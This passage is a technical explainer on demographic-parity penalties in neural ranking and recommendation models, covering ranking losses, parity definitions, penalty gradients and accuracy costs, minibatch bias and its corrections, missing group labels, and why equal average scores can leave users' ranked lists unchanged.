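# Demographic-parity penalties in neural ranking losses: how gaps between group averages are penalised and what accuracy they cost

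## What ranking models predict and what demographic parity asks of them

A demographic-parity penalty is an extra term in the training objective of a ranking or recommendation model. The term grows as the average score of a protected group, such as women or an ethnic minority, moves away from the overall average, so training gives up some accuracy to bring the averages closer. Search engines, job boards and online shops rely on ranking models. When a list ranks people, or recommends jobs or loans to them, its order affects who gets an interview and who hears of a better-paid job. Demographic parity comes from research on yes/no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan. Ranking models output numbers instead, and the requirement can be interpreted in more than one way when applied to numbers.

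### From scores to ranked lists

Suppose a company has one vacancy and four applicants. A ranking model takes a description of the vacancy and of one applicant and returns a numerical score. Software then sorts the applicants from the highest score to the lowest. In *From Noise to Order*, Ebrahimi, Mitra and colleagues (2026) write the model as a function $f$ that takes a feature vector $x$, which describes a query and one item, and returns the score $s = f(x)$. Here the vacancy is the query and the applicants are the items. In a recommender system, a user takes the place of the query. Training also needs a label $y$ for each query-item pair, which in this example is a recruiter's verdict of 1 for suitable or 0 for unsuitable.

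| Position | Applicant | Group | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ben | man | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | David | man | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Aisha | woman | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Carla | woman | 0 | −1 |

The list contains one mistake: David, whom the recruiter thought unsuitable, stands above Aisha.

The function $f$ can be as simple as a linear model, which computes a weighted sum of the features. Matrix factorisation, a long-established recommender method, fits a short vector for every user and another for every item, and takes their dot product as the score. Neural models come in two broad designs, which *A Survey of Model Architectures in Information Retrieval* (Xu, Mo and colleagues, 2025) calls representation-based and interaction-based. A representation-based model encodes the query and the item separately and compares the two vectors, often with a dot product. An interaction-based model processes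 the query and item together, which is slower but usually ranks better. Large search systems tend to combine the two, using a fast model to pick out hundreds or thousands of candidates and a slower one to reorder them. Much of the cleanest evidence on parity penalties comes from linear models and matrix factorisation, so it matters which kind of model a result concerns.

*RankT5* (Zhuang, Qin and colleagues, 2022) describes a modern neural ranker. It modifies T5, a pretrained language model that normally outputs text, to output a single numerical score. The input is the text of the query joined to the text of a candidate document.

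### Three families of ranking loss

Training adjusts the model to make a loss small. The families of ranking loss differ in how many items they look at together.

A pointwise loss compares each score with its own label. The two common forms are squared error and, for 0/1 labels, cross-entropy:

$$\ell_{\text{sq}} = (y_i - s_i)^2, \qquad \ell_{\text{ce}} = -y_i \log \sigma(s_i) - (1-y_i)\log\big(1-\sigma(s_i)\big), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

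Every applicant in the table has a squared error of 1, including Ben, whose score of 2 is above his label of 1 even though first place is right for him. Xu and colleagues describe this as the weakness of the pointwise approach, because ranking is about relative order and the loss doesn't measure that.

A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two items, taken over pairs in which item $i$ has the higher label:

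$$\ell_{\text{pair}} = \phi(s_i - s_j), \qquad \text{for example} \quad \phi(d) = \log\big(1 + e^{-d}\big).$$

The example shown is the logistic form. Ebrahimi and colleagues list the hinge and exponential functions as other choices for $\phi$. The four applicants make four such pairs, and their logistic losses total about 1.99. The one pair in the wrong order, Aisha and David, accounts for 1.31 of that total.

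A listwise loss takes in the whole list. The usual one is softmax cross-entropy:

$$\ell_{\text{list}} = -\sum_i y_i \log \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

The fraction is positive for every item and sums to 1 over the list. *An Alternative Cross Entropy Loss for Learning-to-Rank* (2019) explains that *ListNet*, an early listwise method, treats it as the probability that item $i$ ranks first. That probability is 0.64 for Ben, 0.24 for David, 0.09 for Aisha and 0.03 for Carla. Aisha's low probability produces most of the loss.

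Adding 5 to all four scores leaves the pairwise and listwise losses unchanged, because both depend only on score differences within the list, but it sharply increases the squared error. A pointwise loss therefore ties scores to the scale of the labels, while a pairwise or listwise loss leaves the overall level of each list free. With those two losses, an average score over many lists is less meaningful, which affects any penalty that uses such averages.

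Zhuang and colleagues compared losses from all three families on two public collections of search questions and found that their rankers trained with ranking losses did substantially better than T5 rankers trained with classification losses. Recommenders often learn from clicks or purchases, which don't show what people dislike. According to *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting* (2026), pairwise losses on such data may converge slowly and depend heavily on which unclicked items the training procedure picks as negatives.

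### How researchers measure accuracy

The loss guides training, but researchers usually evaluate the finished model with a separate measure, chosen according to which output matters. In *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems*, Vassøy and Langseth (2023) distinguish rating-based recommenders, which predict the rating a user would give (from 1 to 5, say), from ranking-based ones, which are meant to put the right items at the top of a short list.

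Mean squared error is the natural measure for predicted ratings. It is the average of $(y - s)^2$ over all predictions, and lower is better. Some studies report its square root.

The most common measure for lists is NDCG, normalised discounted cumulative gain. In the version given in *Fairness in Ranking* (Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich, 2022), each item contributes its label divided by $\log_2(i+1)$, where $i$ is its position, and the total is divided by the total for the best possible order. The applicants' list scores $1 + 0.5 = 1.5$ against a best possible 1.63, so its NDCG is 0.92. The worst ordering of these four people would get 0.57. Because NDCG has a high minimum in short lists, a fall of a few hundredths can be a bigger change than it looks.

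Precision at $k$ is the share of the first $k$ items that are relevant. Here, precision at 2 is 0.5 because one of the top two applicants is suitable.

Kendall's tau measures how closely two complete orderings agree. It is the number of pairs they rank the same way minus the number they rank oppositely, divided by the total number of pairs. If the recruiter's full order were Ben, Aisha, David, Carla, the model would have five of the six pairs right and one wrong, for a tau of (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

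### Who belongs to the groups

In the hiring example, the protected group consists of people on the list, so women and men are item-side groups. Recommender researchers also call such groups provider-side when they consist of sellers, authors or artists. Zehlike and colleagues concentrate on item-side groups and call the ranked people candidates.

When the same job site recommends vacancies to its users, the groups are on the user side, and women and men receive lists instead of appearing on them. Vassøy and Langseth's leading example is occupation recommendation, where a model trained on historical data may steer one gender towards lower-paid work or repeat stereotypes about who does which job. In dating and other matching services, people both receive lists and appear on them.

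The average used in a parity requirement depends on whether the groups are made up of items or users. For women, it is the average score they receive as applicants when the groups are item-side, and the average score the model gives to items it ranks for them as users when the groups are user-side.

### Demographic parity for decisions and for scores

For a yes/no decision $\hat{Y}$, demographic parity (or statistical parity) means that the share of positive decisions is the same in every group:

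$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=b).$$

Under demographic parity, if the company invites half of the men to interview, it must also invite half of the women, regardless of their labels. Charpentier (2022), in *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models*, points out that a perfect predictor violates parity if the outcome occurs in a quarter of one group and three quarters of another.

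Whether that counts against parity depends on how far one trusts the labels. In their survey, Zehlike and colleagues cite American SAT results from 2015, in which Black test-takers averaged 428 points in mathematics and white test-takers 534. People who take such scores at face value will see equalisation as a distortion, while those who attribute the gap to unequal schooling will see it as correcting a faulty measurement. A ranker can also learn a gap that arose by chance in its training data. In a worked example from the same survey, a random draw of past applicants places every man above every woman, and a model trained on that draw is likely to treat sex as a sign of quality.

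For scores the general definition is independence: knowing a person's group must tell you nothing about the score. Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, put it as a requirement that the predictions have the same distribution in every group. This is distributional parity:

$$P(s \le t \mid G=a) = P(s \le t \mid G=b) \quad \text{for every } t.$$

Mean parity is the weaker condition that the averages agree:

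$$\mathbb{E}[s \mid G=a] = \mathbb{E}[s \mid G=b].$$

Charpentier calls equal distributions across groups strong demographic fairness and equal averages weak demographic fairness. For yes/no decisions the two are equivalent, because the average of a 0/1 variable determines its whole distribution. For scores they are not, because two groups can have the same average score but different distributions.

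Two related quantities measure departures from mean parity. The group-mean gap is the difference between two groups' average scores. The group deviation is one group's average minus the average over everyone, which Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Online augmented plug-in inference for multi-group fair prediction*, write for linear models as

$$\Delta_g = \mathbb{E}[s \mid G=g] - \mathbb{E}[s].$$

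In the table, the men average 1.5, the women −0.5 and everyone together 0.5. The two groups therefore deviate from the overall average by +1 and −1, and the gap between them is 2, although each group contains one suitable and one unsuitable applicant.

Distributional parity implies mean parity, because groups with the same score distribution have the same average score. The converse is false, and *Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives a small counterexample. In a hiring version of it, four women score 0.4, a fifth woman scores 0.9, and six men all score 0.5. Both groups average 0.5, so mean parity holds exactly, but a company that interviews everyone who scores at least 0.5 will interview all six men and only one woman.

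The averages don't show this because, for scores between 0 and 1, a group's average equals its pass rate averaged over every possible cut-off. For cut-offs between 0.4 and 0.5, the women's pass rate is 80 percentage points below the men's. Between 0.5 and 0.9, it is 20 points above, since only the one strong woman passes. The second range is four times as long, so the two differences cancel. Han and colleagues also observed the effect in a small neural network trained to predict from US census survey data whether a person has a job. With a penalty on the gap between the average predictions for women and men, the averages were almost equal, but the two distributions stayed visibly different. The network classified people rather than ranking them, but the arithmetic of averages is the same.

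Researchers still use averages for practical reasons. A decision rate depends on a cut-off that may change or may not exist, and *FairSHAP* (2025) gives this as its reason for comparing average scores. Decision rates also change in jumps, because a small change in one score either flips one decision or changes none. Gradient-based training needs a quantity that varies smoothly with the scores, as a group average does. Shi and colleagues state that for classifiers the average is only a stand-in, and that shrinking the differences between averages may not shrink the gap in decisions. In linear regression, where the predicted number is itself the output, mean parity can be the target.

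Distributional parity has its own drawback because it also constrains parts of the score range where nobody is worried about fairness. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) proposes a compromise that requires parity only at a few chosen quantiles or thresholds.

Zehlike and colleagues stress that a person's place in a ranking depends on everyone else in it, whereas a classifier can label each person independently. For example, when the top-ranked applicants are invited to interview, the cut-off is the score of the lowest-ranked person invited.

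### Before, during or after training

A developer who wants parity can intervene at three stages. Pre-processing changes the training data, for instance by correcting or reweighting past hiring decisions the developer believes are biased. In-processing changes how the model is trained. A parity penalty is an in-processing method because it adds the squared group deviation, multiplied by a weight, to the ranking loss. Post-processing rearranges the model's output without changing the model.

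Zehlike and colleagues illustrate post-processing with eight college applicants, four of them women. The four highest-ranked applicants get an interview. Sorting by score selects three men and one woman. Swapping the fourth and fifth applicants selects two men and two women, and lowers the total score of the interviewed group from 47 to 45.

Re-ranking of this kind can guarantee a protected group its share of the top places in every list, which a penalty cannot do because it acts on training data and the balance may differ among new applicants. But re-ranking by group requires data on each person's group every time the system produces a list, while a penalised model needs that data only during training, unless group membership is one of its inputs. Zehlike and colleagues add that intervening at the moment of decision may invite legal challenge, and cite *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a United States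 Supreme Court case about promotion tests for firefighters.

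## How the squared group-mean penalty works

A developer who trains a ranker with this penalty minimises the sum of two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \ell_{\text{rank}}(\theta) + \lambda\,(\bar s_p - \bar s)^2 .$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters, and $\ell_{\text{rank}}$ is the ranking loss averaged over the training examples. The group deviation $\Delta_p$ is the difference between the protected group's average score $\bar s_p$ and the average score over everyone, $\bar s$. The developer sets the penalty weight $\lambda \ge 0$ before training, usually after trying several values.

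Squaring removes the sign, so a group that scores 0.1 above the average adds as much to the sum as one that scores 0.1 below it. It also weights large deviations disproportionately, so halving a deviation cuts its contribution by three quarters. The penalty is almost flat near parity, which limits how close to parity training can get.

### From film ratings to many groups

The idea goes back to *Efficiency Improvement of Neutrality-Enhanced Recommendation* (2013), in which Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues tried to make a film recommender's predicted ratings independent of a chosen attribute, such as a film's release year or the user's gender. They were mainly worried about filter bubbles, where a recommender learns people's tastes and then narrows what they see. They also noted that the method could help a shopping site treat its suppliers fairly, or keep legally restricted information out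 of recommendations.

Their model was a matrix factorisation that predicts star ratings. To its squared error they added a mean-matching term,

$$\eta\,(\bar s_1 - \bar s_0)^2,$$

where $\bar s_1$ and $\bar s_0$ are the average predicted ratings of two groups and $\eta$ does the job of $\lambda$. Mean matching squares the gap between the groups, whereas the penalty at the head of this section squares one group's distance from the overall average.

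The researchers used mean matching because it was fast. They had earlier penalised mutual information, which measures any statistical dependence between ratings and groups, but that penalty has no convenient gradient, and their program could not process 100,000 ratings in several days. Mean matching took minutes. They acknowledged that, because it works with averages, it may make ratings much more neutral for one user and hardly change them for another. They also tried a stricter term, which requires predicting every rating twice, once for each value of the attribute, and squaring the difference. It took about twice as long to compute, and they doubted whether it made sense to ask how a man would have rated a film had he been a woman. *Recommendation Independence* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2018) describes their earlier methods as simply matching means and adds penalties that also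 cover the variance.

Mean matching handles two groups only. For $K$ groups, Shi and colleagues add up all the squared deviations and weight each by the square of the group's share of the population, $\pi_g$:

$$\lambda \sum_{g=1}^{K} \pi_g^2\, \Delta_g^2 .$$

The squared shares are a by-product of how Shi and colleagues derive the penalty. They start from the covariance between group membership and the score, which equals $\pi_g \Delta_g$, and then square it. In their linear regression, they halve both the loss and the penalty, which doesn't change the solution.

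Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026), in *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*, use the variance of the group averages instead. For separate groups this is

$$\alpha \sum_{g=1}^{K} \pi_g\, \Delta_g^2 ,$$

with the plain share as the weight. They train neural networks, and their version also covers attributes that don't divide people into groups at all, such as the ten percentages that describe the ethnic and age make-up of a town. There is then no group to average over. A second network learns to predict the score from the attributes alone, and its output serves as the average score for people with those attributes.

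The weights determine how much each group's deviation adds to the penalty. If one group makes up 2% of the population and another makes up 20%, and their deviations are equal, the small group contributes a hundredth as much as the large one under squared shares, a tenth as much under plain shares, and the same amount without weights. Someone who adds the penalty to protect small minorities would do well to check which version the software implements.

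### Why group size changes the pressure

Even with a single protected group and no weights, size comes in through the overall average, because the protected group is part of it. If the group has a share $\pi$ of the population and everyone else averages $\bar s_o$, then $\bar s = \pi \bar s_p + (1-\pi)\bar s_o$, and therefore

$$\Delta_p = \bar s_p - \bar s = (1-\pi)(\bar s_p - \bar s_o).$$

The deviation is $1-\pi$ times the group-mean gap. If women score 0.2 lower than men on average, the size of their deviation is 0.196 when they are 2% of applicants and 0.04 when they are 80%. After squaring, the same gap and the same $\lambda$ give a penalty 24 times as large in the first case. A $\lambda$ that worked for an engineering job board with few women applicants may therefore have very little effect on a nursing board where most applicants are women.

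### The push on each score

Training responds to the gradient of the penalty, so it helps to see what that gradient is for each person's score. Let $n_p$ be the number of protected candidates and $N$ the number of all candidates. Differentiating the penalty gives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial s_i}\,\lambda\Delta_p^2 = \begin{cases} 2\lambda\Delta_p\left(\dfrac{1}{n_p}-\dfrac{1}{N}\right) & \text{if } i \text{ is protected},\\[2ex] -\dfrac{2\lambda\Delta_p}{N} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

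If 20 protected candidates average 0.3 and 80 others average 0.5, the overall average is 0.46. The protected group's deviation from it is −0.16, and the square of that is 0.0256. Each protected score has a gradient of $2 \times (-0.16) \times (0.05 - 0.01)\lambda = -0.0128\lambda$, and each of the other scores has a gradient of $+0.0032\lambda$. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so protected scores go up and the rest go down, a quarter as far. The gradients sum to zero because $20 \times 0.0128 = 80 \times 0.0032$, so the penalty would leave the overall average at 0.46 if the model could move every score freely.

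The penalty depends only on group averages, so its gradient is exactly the same for the best protected candidate's score as for the worst's. If the prediction loss is mean squared error, its gradient on each score is $2(s_i - y_i)/N$, and adding the penalty is equivalent, at that point in training, to raising every protected candidate's label by $0.64\lambda$ and lowering everyone else's by $0.16\lambda$. These shifts shrink as the gap closes.

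For the variance version, Petrulionyte and colleagues derive a gradient for each score that is proportional to its group's deviation. In the example, this gradient is $-0.0032\alpha$ for protected candidates and $+0.0008\alpha$ for the others. These values have the same signs as the $\lambda$ penalty's gradients but are a quarter of the size, so $\alpha$ would have to be four times $\lambda$ to match them.

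A real model can't usually move one score at a time. It changes its parameters, and every candidate with similar features feels the change:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \lambda\Delta_p^2 = 2\lambda\Delta_p\Big(\underset{\text{protected}}{\text{average}}\,\nabla_\theta s_i \;-\; \underset{\text{everyone}}{\text{average}}\,\nabla_\theta s_i\Big).$$

Suppose the model doesn't take sex as an input, but women's applications mention part-time work more often than men's. The penalty then makes the model give more credit for part-time work. This also helps men who worked part-time, but it doesn't help women who never did.

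### How much of the gap remains, and what closing it costs

The outcome of training has an exact formula in one simple case, where the prediction loss is mean squared error and the model can add any constant to all the scores of a group, as it can when group membership is one of its inputs. Let $d$ be the gap without a penalty.

Without a penalty, the model's errors average to zero within each group, because otherwise a constant shift would reduce them. Shifting a group's scores by $c$ from there raises that group's mean squared error by exactly $c^2$. The cheapest way to shrink the gap by an amount $r$ is to move the protected group by $(1-\pi)r$ and everyone else by $\pi r$ in the opposite direction. The added error is

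$$\pi(1-\pi)^2r^2 + (1-\pi)\pi^2r^2 = \pi(1-\pi)\,r^2 .$$

If a gap $\delta$ remains, the reduction is $r = d-\delta$, so training minimises

$$\pi(1-\pi)(d-\delta)^2 + \lambda(1-\pi)^2\delta^2 .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\delta = d\,\frac{\pi}{\pi + \lambda(1-\pi)} .$$

For the hundred candidates, with $\pi = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 1$, the penalty narrows the gap from 0.2 to 0.04. The protected average rises from 0.3 to 0.428 and the other average falls from 0.5 to 0.468. Mean squared error rises by 0.0041, compared with 0.0064 for full parity.

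No finite $\lambda$ makes $\delta$ zero. As the gap closes, the slope of the squared penalty shrinks to zero, while the prediction loss keeps pulling the averages apart. Closing 90% of the gap in this example takes $\lambda = 2.25$, and closing 99% takes about 25. A penalty on the absolute deviation has a constant slope as the gap closes and would reach exact parity at $\lambda = 0.08$, but it has a kink at zero that gradient training handles badly. Anyone who needs exact parity can impose it as a constraint. *Mean Parity Fair Regression in RKHS* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2023) does this for kernel regression, a method that predicts from similarities between examples. It searches only functions with equal group averages, and the best of those has a closed form.

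The added error grows with the square of the reduction in the gap, so closing a fraction $f$ of the gap adds $f^2$ times the error that full parity would add. Closing half the gap adds a quarter of that error, and closing 90% adds 81%, so the last tenth of the gap accounts for 19%.

The formula also puts the different versions of the penalty on a common scale. The table shows how much of the original gap remains at a weight of 1 when there are two groups, squared error is the loss and the averages can move freely.

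| Penalty | Protected share 2% | Protected share 20% | Protected share 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared deviation of the protected group | 2% | 20% | 50% |
| Squared gap between the groups (Kamishima and colleagues) | 2% | 14% | 20% |
| Squared deviations weighted by share (Petrulionyte and colleagues) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Squared deviations weighted by squared share (Shi and colleagues) | 96% | 76% | 67% |

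Under the single-group penalty, small groups get close to parity at a modest penalty weight because their errors barely affect overall accuracy. Under weighting by squared share, small groups need a larger penalty weight than large groups to get equally close. Weighting by plain share is the only version in which the proportion of the gap closed, $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, doesn't depend on group size. Penalty weights from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same version of the penalty and scale the prediction loss the same way. If the loss is a sum over 100,000 examples instead of an average, $\lambda$ has to be 100,000 times as large to have the same effect.

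In the 2013 film recommender, each group's average prediction could move freely. Kamishima and colleagues gave each group its own full set of parameters, including a constant that they left out of the regularisation (the usual extra term that keeps parameters small). The best way to match the group means on the training ratings is then to add one constant to every prediction for one group and subtract another from every prediction for the other, without changing anything else in the model.

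The starting gap cancels out of the formula, so a given weight should close the same proportion of any gap. However, they found that on a small set of 9,409 ratings, mean matching reduced the initial 0.36-point gap between old and new films but not the initial 0.024-point gap between men and women. They thought the gender gap was already too small for the term to have any effect, but the formula does not support that explanation. The optimiser may have stopped early. Noise could also explain the result, because ratings that vary by about one point give the difference between two group averages a standard error of at least 0.02 in a data set of that size. If they measured the gender gap on held-out ratings, as they did the prediction errors, training could hardly have removed it.

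For linear regression the $f^2$ rule holds exactly even when the model can't see group membership. Shi and colleagues give the penalised coefficients as $(G + \lambda C^\top C)^{-1} g_Y$, where $G$ and $g_Y$ contain the average products of the features with each other and with the label, and $C$ contains the covariances between groups and features. Let $u$ be the difference between the two groups' average feature vectors. It follows from the same algebra that reducing the gap by $r$ adds at least

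$$\frac{r^2}{q}, \qquad q = u^\top G^{-1} u,$$

to the mean squared error. The quantity $q$ is never larger than $1/(\pi(1-\pi))$, and it reaches that value only if some weighted sum of the features identifies the group perfectly. So parity costs least when the model can tell who belongs to which group. If the features give only half the maximum $q$, every reduction in the gap costs twice as much, and at $\lambda = 1$ a third of the gap remains in the example instead of a fifth.

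This rule is not guaranteed to hold for neural networks or other ranking losses. It should still be roughly right for small reductions in the gap, because a smooth loss is flat at its minimum and small steps away from there increase it very little. The rule describes the training loss, and NDCG need not follow the same curve because it changes only when two items swap places.

### Why small batches distort the penalty

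All of this assumes that the group averages are known. Neural networks train on minibatches, random samples of perhaps a few hundred examples, and update their parameters after each one. This works for an ordinary prediction loss because the average loss over a random sample is correct on average. The penalty squares the difference between group averages, so its value computed on a minibatch is not correct on average.

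Let a batch contain $n_1$ protected examples and $n_0$ others, with scores that have standard deviation $\sigma$ within each group. The expected squared gap in the batch is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat s_1 - \hat s_0)^2\big] = \delta^2 + \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_0}\right),$$

where $\hat s_1$ and $\hat s_0$ are the batch averages and $\delta$ is the true gap. Chance differences between the averages can go either way, but their squares are always positive and never cancel. In a batch of 256 with 26 protected examples, the extra term is $0.043\sigma^2$, the square of a gap of about $0.21\sigma$. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, a model with perfectly equal averages pays the same penalty, on average, as one with a gap of 0.05 would pay if nothing were left to chance.

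Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn (2022) prove in *Metrizing Fairness* that the same overstatement affects a broad family of parity penalties. The overstatement matters because the extra term depends on $\sigma$, which changes with the model. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by making the scores less spread out, which does not improve parity.

The compression falls mainly on the protected group, whose batch average is taken over only 26 people and is the main source of the noise. If the loss is squared error and the model can stretch or compress each group's scores separately, the best solution for the penalised batches multiplies the spread of the protected group's scores by $1/(1+0.31\lambda)$ and that of everyone else's by $1/(1+0.004\lambda)$. At $\lambda = 1$ the protected scores lose 23% of their spread and the others 0.4%. The strongest protected candidates lose out because compression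 pulls their scores down towards their group's average. With ten times the batch size and the same proportions, the protected group's loss of spread falls to 3%.

Group means are often noisier in ranking because a batch usually consists of whole lists, and scores in the same list tend to be similar since they share a query or a user. When groups are defined by user, a batch of 256 scores may come from 16 users, of whom one or two are in the protected group. The noise then depends more on the number of users than on the number of scores.

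Biased gradients can also keep training from converging to the right solution. *f-FERM* (2023) makes this point about penalties on the dependence between predictions and groups, and *Dr. FERMI* (2023) adds that naive minibatching may even produce unfair models. Rychener and colleagues showed the problem by training a small neural network with one hidden layer on artificial data, with a penalty on whole score distributions. With uncorrected batches of 4, the test loss stopped improving after about 500 samples and stayed relatively high. With batches of 50, it fell slowly because the network was updated only once every 50 samples, and it was still falling after 4,000 samples. After they corrected the bias, batches of 4 gave both fast training and a low final loss. These numbers don't carry over to the group-mean penalty, but the source of the bias is the same.

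### Correcting the distortion

The most direct remedy is to subtract the noise. Rychener and colleagues construct an estimate of the squared distance between two groups that is right on average, and for group averages it reduces to

$$(\hat s_1 - \hat s_0)^2 - \frac{v_1}{n_1} - \frac{v_0}{n_0},$$

where $v_1$ and $v_0$ are the usual sample variances of the scores in the batch. Each group needs at least two examples, or its variance is undefined. When examples arrive in a stream, Rychener and colleagues keep filling the batch until that condition holds. This makes the batch size random and biases the prediction loss in turn, so they add a correction for that as well. With a fixed data set they draw a set number from each group, in proportion to its share of the data, and need no second correction.

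Lowy, Baharlouei and colleagues (2021), in *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization*, take a different route with a method they call FERMI. They work on classification, with a penalty that measures dependence between decisions and groups, and rewrite the penalty as the maximum of a simpler expression over some auxiliary numbers. The group-mean penalty allows the same trick:

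$$\Delta_p^2 = \max_w\,(2w\Delta_p - w^2).$$

With $w$ fixed, the expression in brackets is linear in the scores, so each example contributes separately. A batch of any size then gives a gradient that is correct on average, provided the group's share is computed from the full data set. Training alternates between changing the model to lower the objective and changing $w$ to raise it. Each step on $w$ moves it part of the way towards the deviation in the current batch, so $w$ is a running average of the deviation.

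Lowy and colleagues prove that FERMI converges for any batch size, though a larger penalty weight requires more steps. They tested it on US census data, using logistic regression, a linear model, to predict whether a person earns over $50,000 and measuring parity between men and women. Batches of 4 gave almost the same trade-off between error and parity as using all the data at every step. With batches of a single example, the rival methods did no better than a baseline that randomly replaces some of the model's answers with the more common answer.

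Many developers use running averages without the surrounding theory. *Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior* (2024) describes one for the average loss, which its method needs at every step and which is unstable in small batches. Each new value is 0.99 times the old one plus 0.01 times the batch average. If batches are independent, applying the same formula to the gap between two groups would cut the noise by a factor of 14, from $0.21\sigma$ to about $0.015\sigma$. The drawback is that the average responds slowly to changes. If it starts at zero, that arbitrary value still has a weight of 37% after 100 batches, and later in training the average mixes scores from many earlier versions of the model.

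Linear models don't have the delay, because a linear model's average score for a group is its coefficients applied to the group's average features, and those features don't change during training. Shi and colleagues can therefore keep running sums over every example seen so far and apply the latest coefficients to them, without revisiting any example. However, each example then influences every later estimate of the penalty, and confidence intervals for the coefficients that ignore this can be wrong.

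Larger batches and balanced batches both reduce the noise for any model. With 128 examples from each group, the extra term in a batch of 256 falls from $(0.21\sigma)^2$ to $(0.125\sigma)^2$. An unbalanced batch would need about 700 examples to make the term as small. Balancing also changes the prediction loss, because protected examples now make up half of each batch instead of a tenth. Unless the developer reweights the examples to correct for this, the model learns to predict well for an evenly split population rather than the real one.

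Memory often limits the batch size, and most of it is used to store values needed for calculating gradients. *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) describes a way to reduce this limitation for a penalty on whole distributions. Each training step draws extra examples from each group and computes their scores but not their gradients. The group statistics are then calculated from more people, and training takes only modestly longer.

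*FairBatch* (2020) addresses fairness by changing the make-up of training batches, without adding a penalty. During training, it measures the current model's fairness and adjusts each group's share of the next batches accordingly, which is a form of reweighting. The developer only has to replace the code that selects examples. The method covers demographic parity and other fairness criteria.

Equal group averages within every batch don't guarantee equal averages overall. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) splits the overall gap into a part that would exist if every batch had the same group proportions and a correction for variation in those proportions. The correction can be large when each batch is a list. Suppose one vacancy attracts 90 women and 10 men, all with scores of 0.6, and another attracts 10 women and 90 men, all with scores of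 0.2. The gap within each list is zero, so a penalty computed list by list is also zero, even though women average 0.56 overall and men 0.24. Shuffling lists together, or keeping the proportions constant, brings the within-batch gap closer to the overall gap.

No treatment of batches can remove the noise in the training set itself. With 200 protected people and 1,800 others, chance alone produces a gap of about $0.07\sigma$, and a penalty that drives the training gap to zero may just be fitting it. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, trained neural classifiers on COMPAS, a data set of American criminal defendants, with gender as the protected attribute. The parity gap was larger on new data than on the training data, especially when there were few training examples. Some fairness penalties doubled that difference compared with training without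 one. Laakom and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the difference that grows with

$$\frac{1}{n_0+2}+\frac{1}{n_1+2},$$

which, for a given total, is smallest when the groups are equal in size. Balanced batches improved parity on the test data in their experiments.

### When group labels are missing

Many organisations don't know the sex or ethnicity of everyone in their data, because the law restricts collection or people decline to answer. The penalty still works with partial labels if the labels are missing randomly, because the average over labelled women then estimates the average over all women. The overall average can be computed without labels, so penalising a group's deviation from it has a small advantage over penalising the gap between two groups, which requires labels for both.

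The gap estimate is less precise when fewer people have a label. If only a tenth do, a batch of 256 contains two or three labelled protected examples instead of 26, and the noise in the gap rises from $0.21\sigma$ to about $0.65\sigma$. More than a quarter of randomly drawn batches would contain fewer than two labelled protected people, too few for the variance correction. Running averages are then almost essential.

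Lowy and colleagues tried this on the census data by hiding 90% of the gender entries at random, which left about 3,000 people with labels. FERMI's trade-off between error and parity was only slightly worse than with complete labels. The other methods got much worse and barely beat the crude baseline. The test used a single data set and a linear model, and the researchers suspect that FERMI did well because the entries were hidden at random.

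Labels in real records are seldom missing at random. Suppose half of the women score 0.2 and half score 0.4, and the higher-scoring women are half as likely to state their sex. The labelled women then average 0.27, although the average for all women is 0.3. This makes women appear further behind than they are, so the penalty would push their scores up too far. Guessing the missing labels, for instance from first names, has the opposite effect, because wrong guesses mix the two groups. The measured gap is then smaller than the real one, and the penalty is too weak.

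Group averages can't be computed without group labels, so *Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior* proposes reducing the variance of the loss across all individuals instead. This aims to make prediction errors similar for everyone, but it can leave the groups' average scores as far apart as before.

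## Why equal average scores can leave rankings unequal

The squared group-mean penalty acts on average scores, but users see only the order of a list. An average measures only the overall level of the scores, which does not affect their order. Training can therefore equalise the averages while leaving the lists as unequal as before. How easily this happens depends first on whether the groups consist of users or items.

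### Groups of users

Suppose a job site scores three vacancies for two users, Anna and Mark, whose scores are typical of women and men respectively.

| Vacancy | Mark | Anna | Anna, plus 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Office assistant | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Driver | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The group-mean gap is 0.2. Adding 0.2 to all of Anna's scores closes it and brings the penalty to zero, but the order of her list doesn't change. The site still recommends the assistant's job first to her and the manager's job first to Mark.

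Adding the same constant to all of a user's scores does not change a pairwise or softmax loss. Each score can be written as $s_{ui} = m_u + d_{ui}$, where $m_u$ is the average of user $u$'s scores and $d_{ui}$ is the distance of item $i$ from that average. The loss depends only on the $d_{ui}$, because $m_u$ cancels when one score in a list is subtracted from another. The penalty depends only on the $m_u$. If the model can set the two parts separately, then at any positive penalty weight the best solution has equal group averages and exactly the lists that training would have produced without a penalty. A developer who plots accuracy against parity will see the gap disappear while NDCG stays the same, which looks like an ideal result.

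Many of the losses used with neural rankers have the same invariance. *RD-Suite* (2023) lists the pairwise logistic loss, the softmax loss and the ApproxNDCG loss, a smooth approximation of NDCG. *Explain then Rank* (2024) notes the problem for rankers built on BERT, a pretrained language model.

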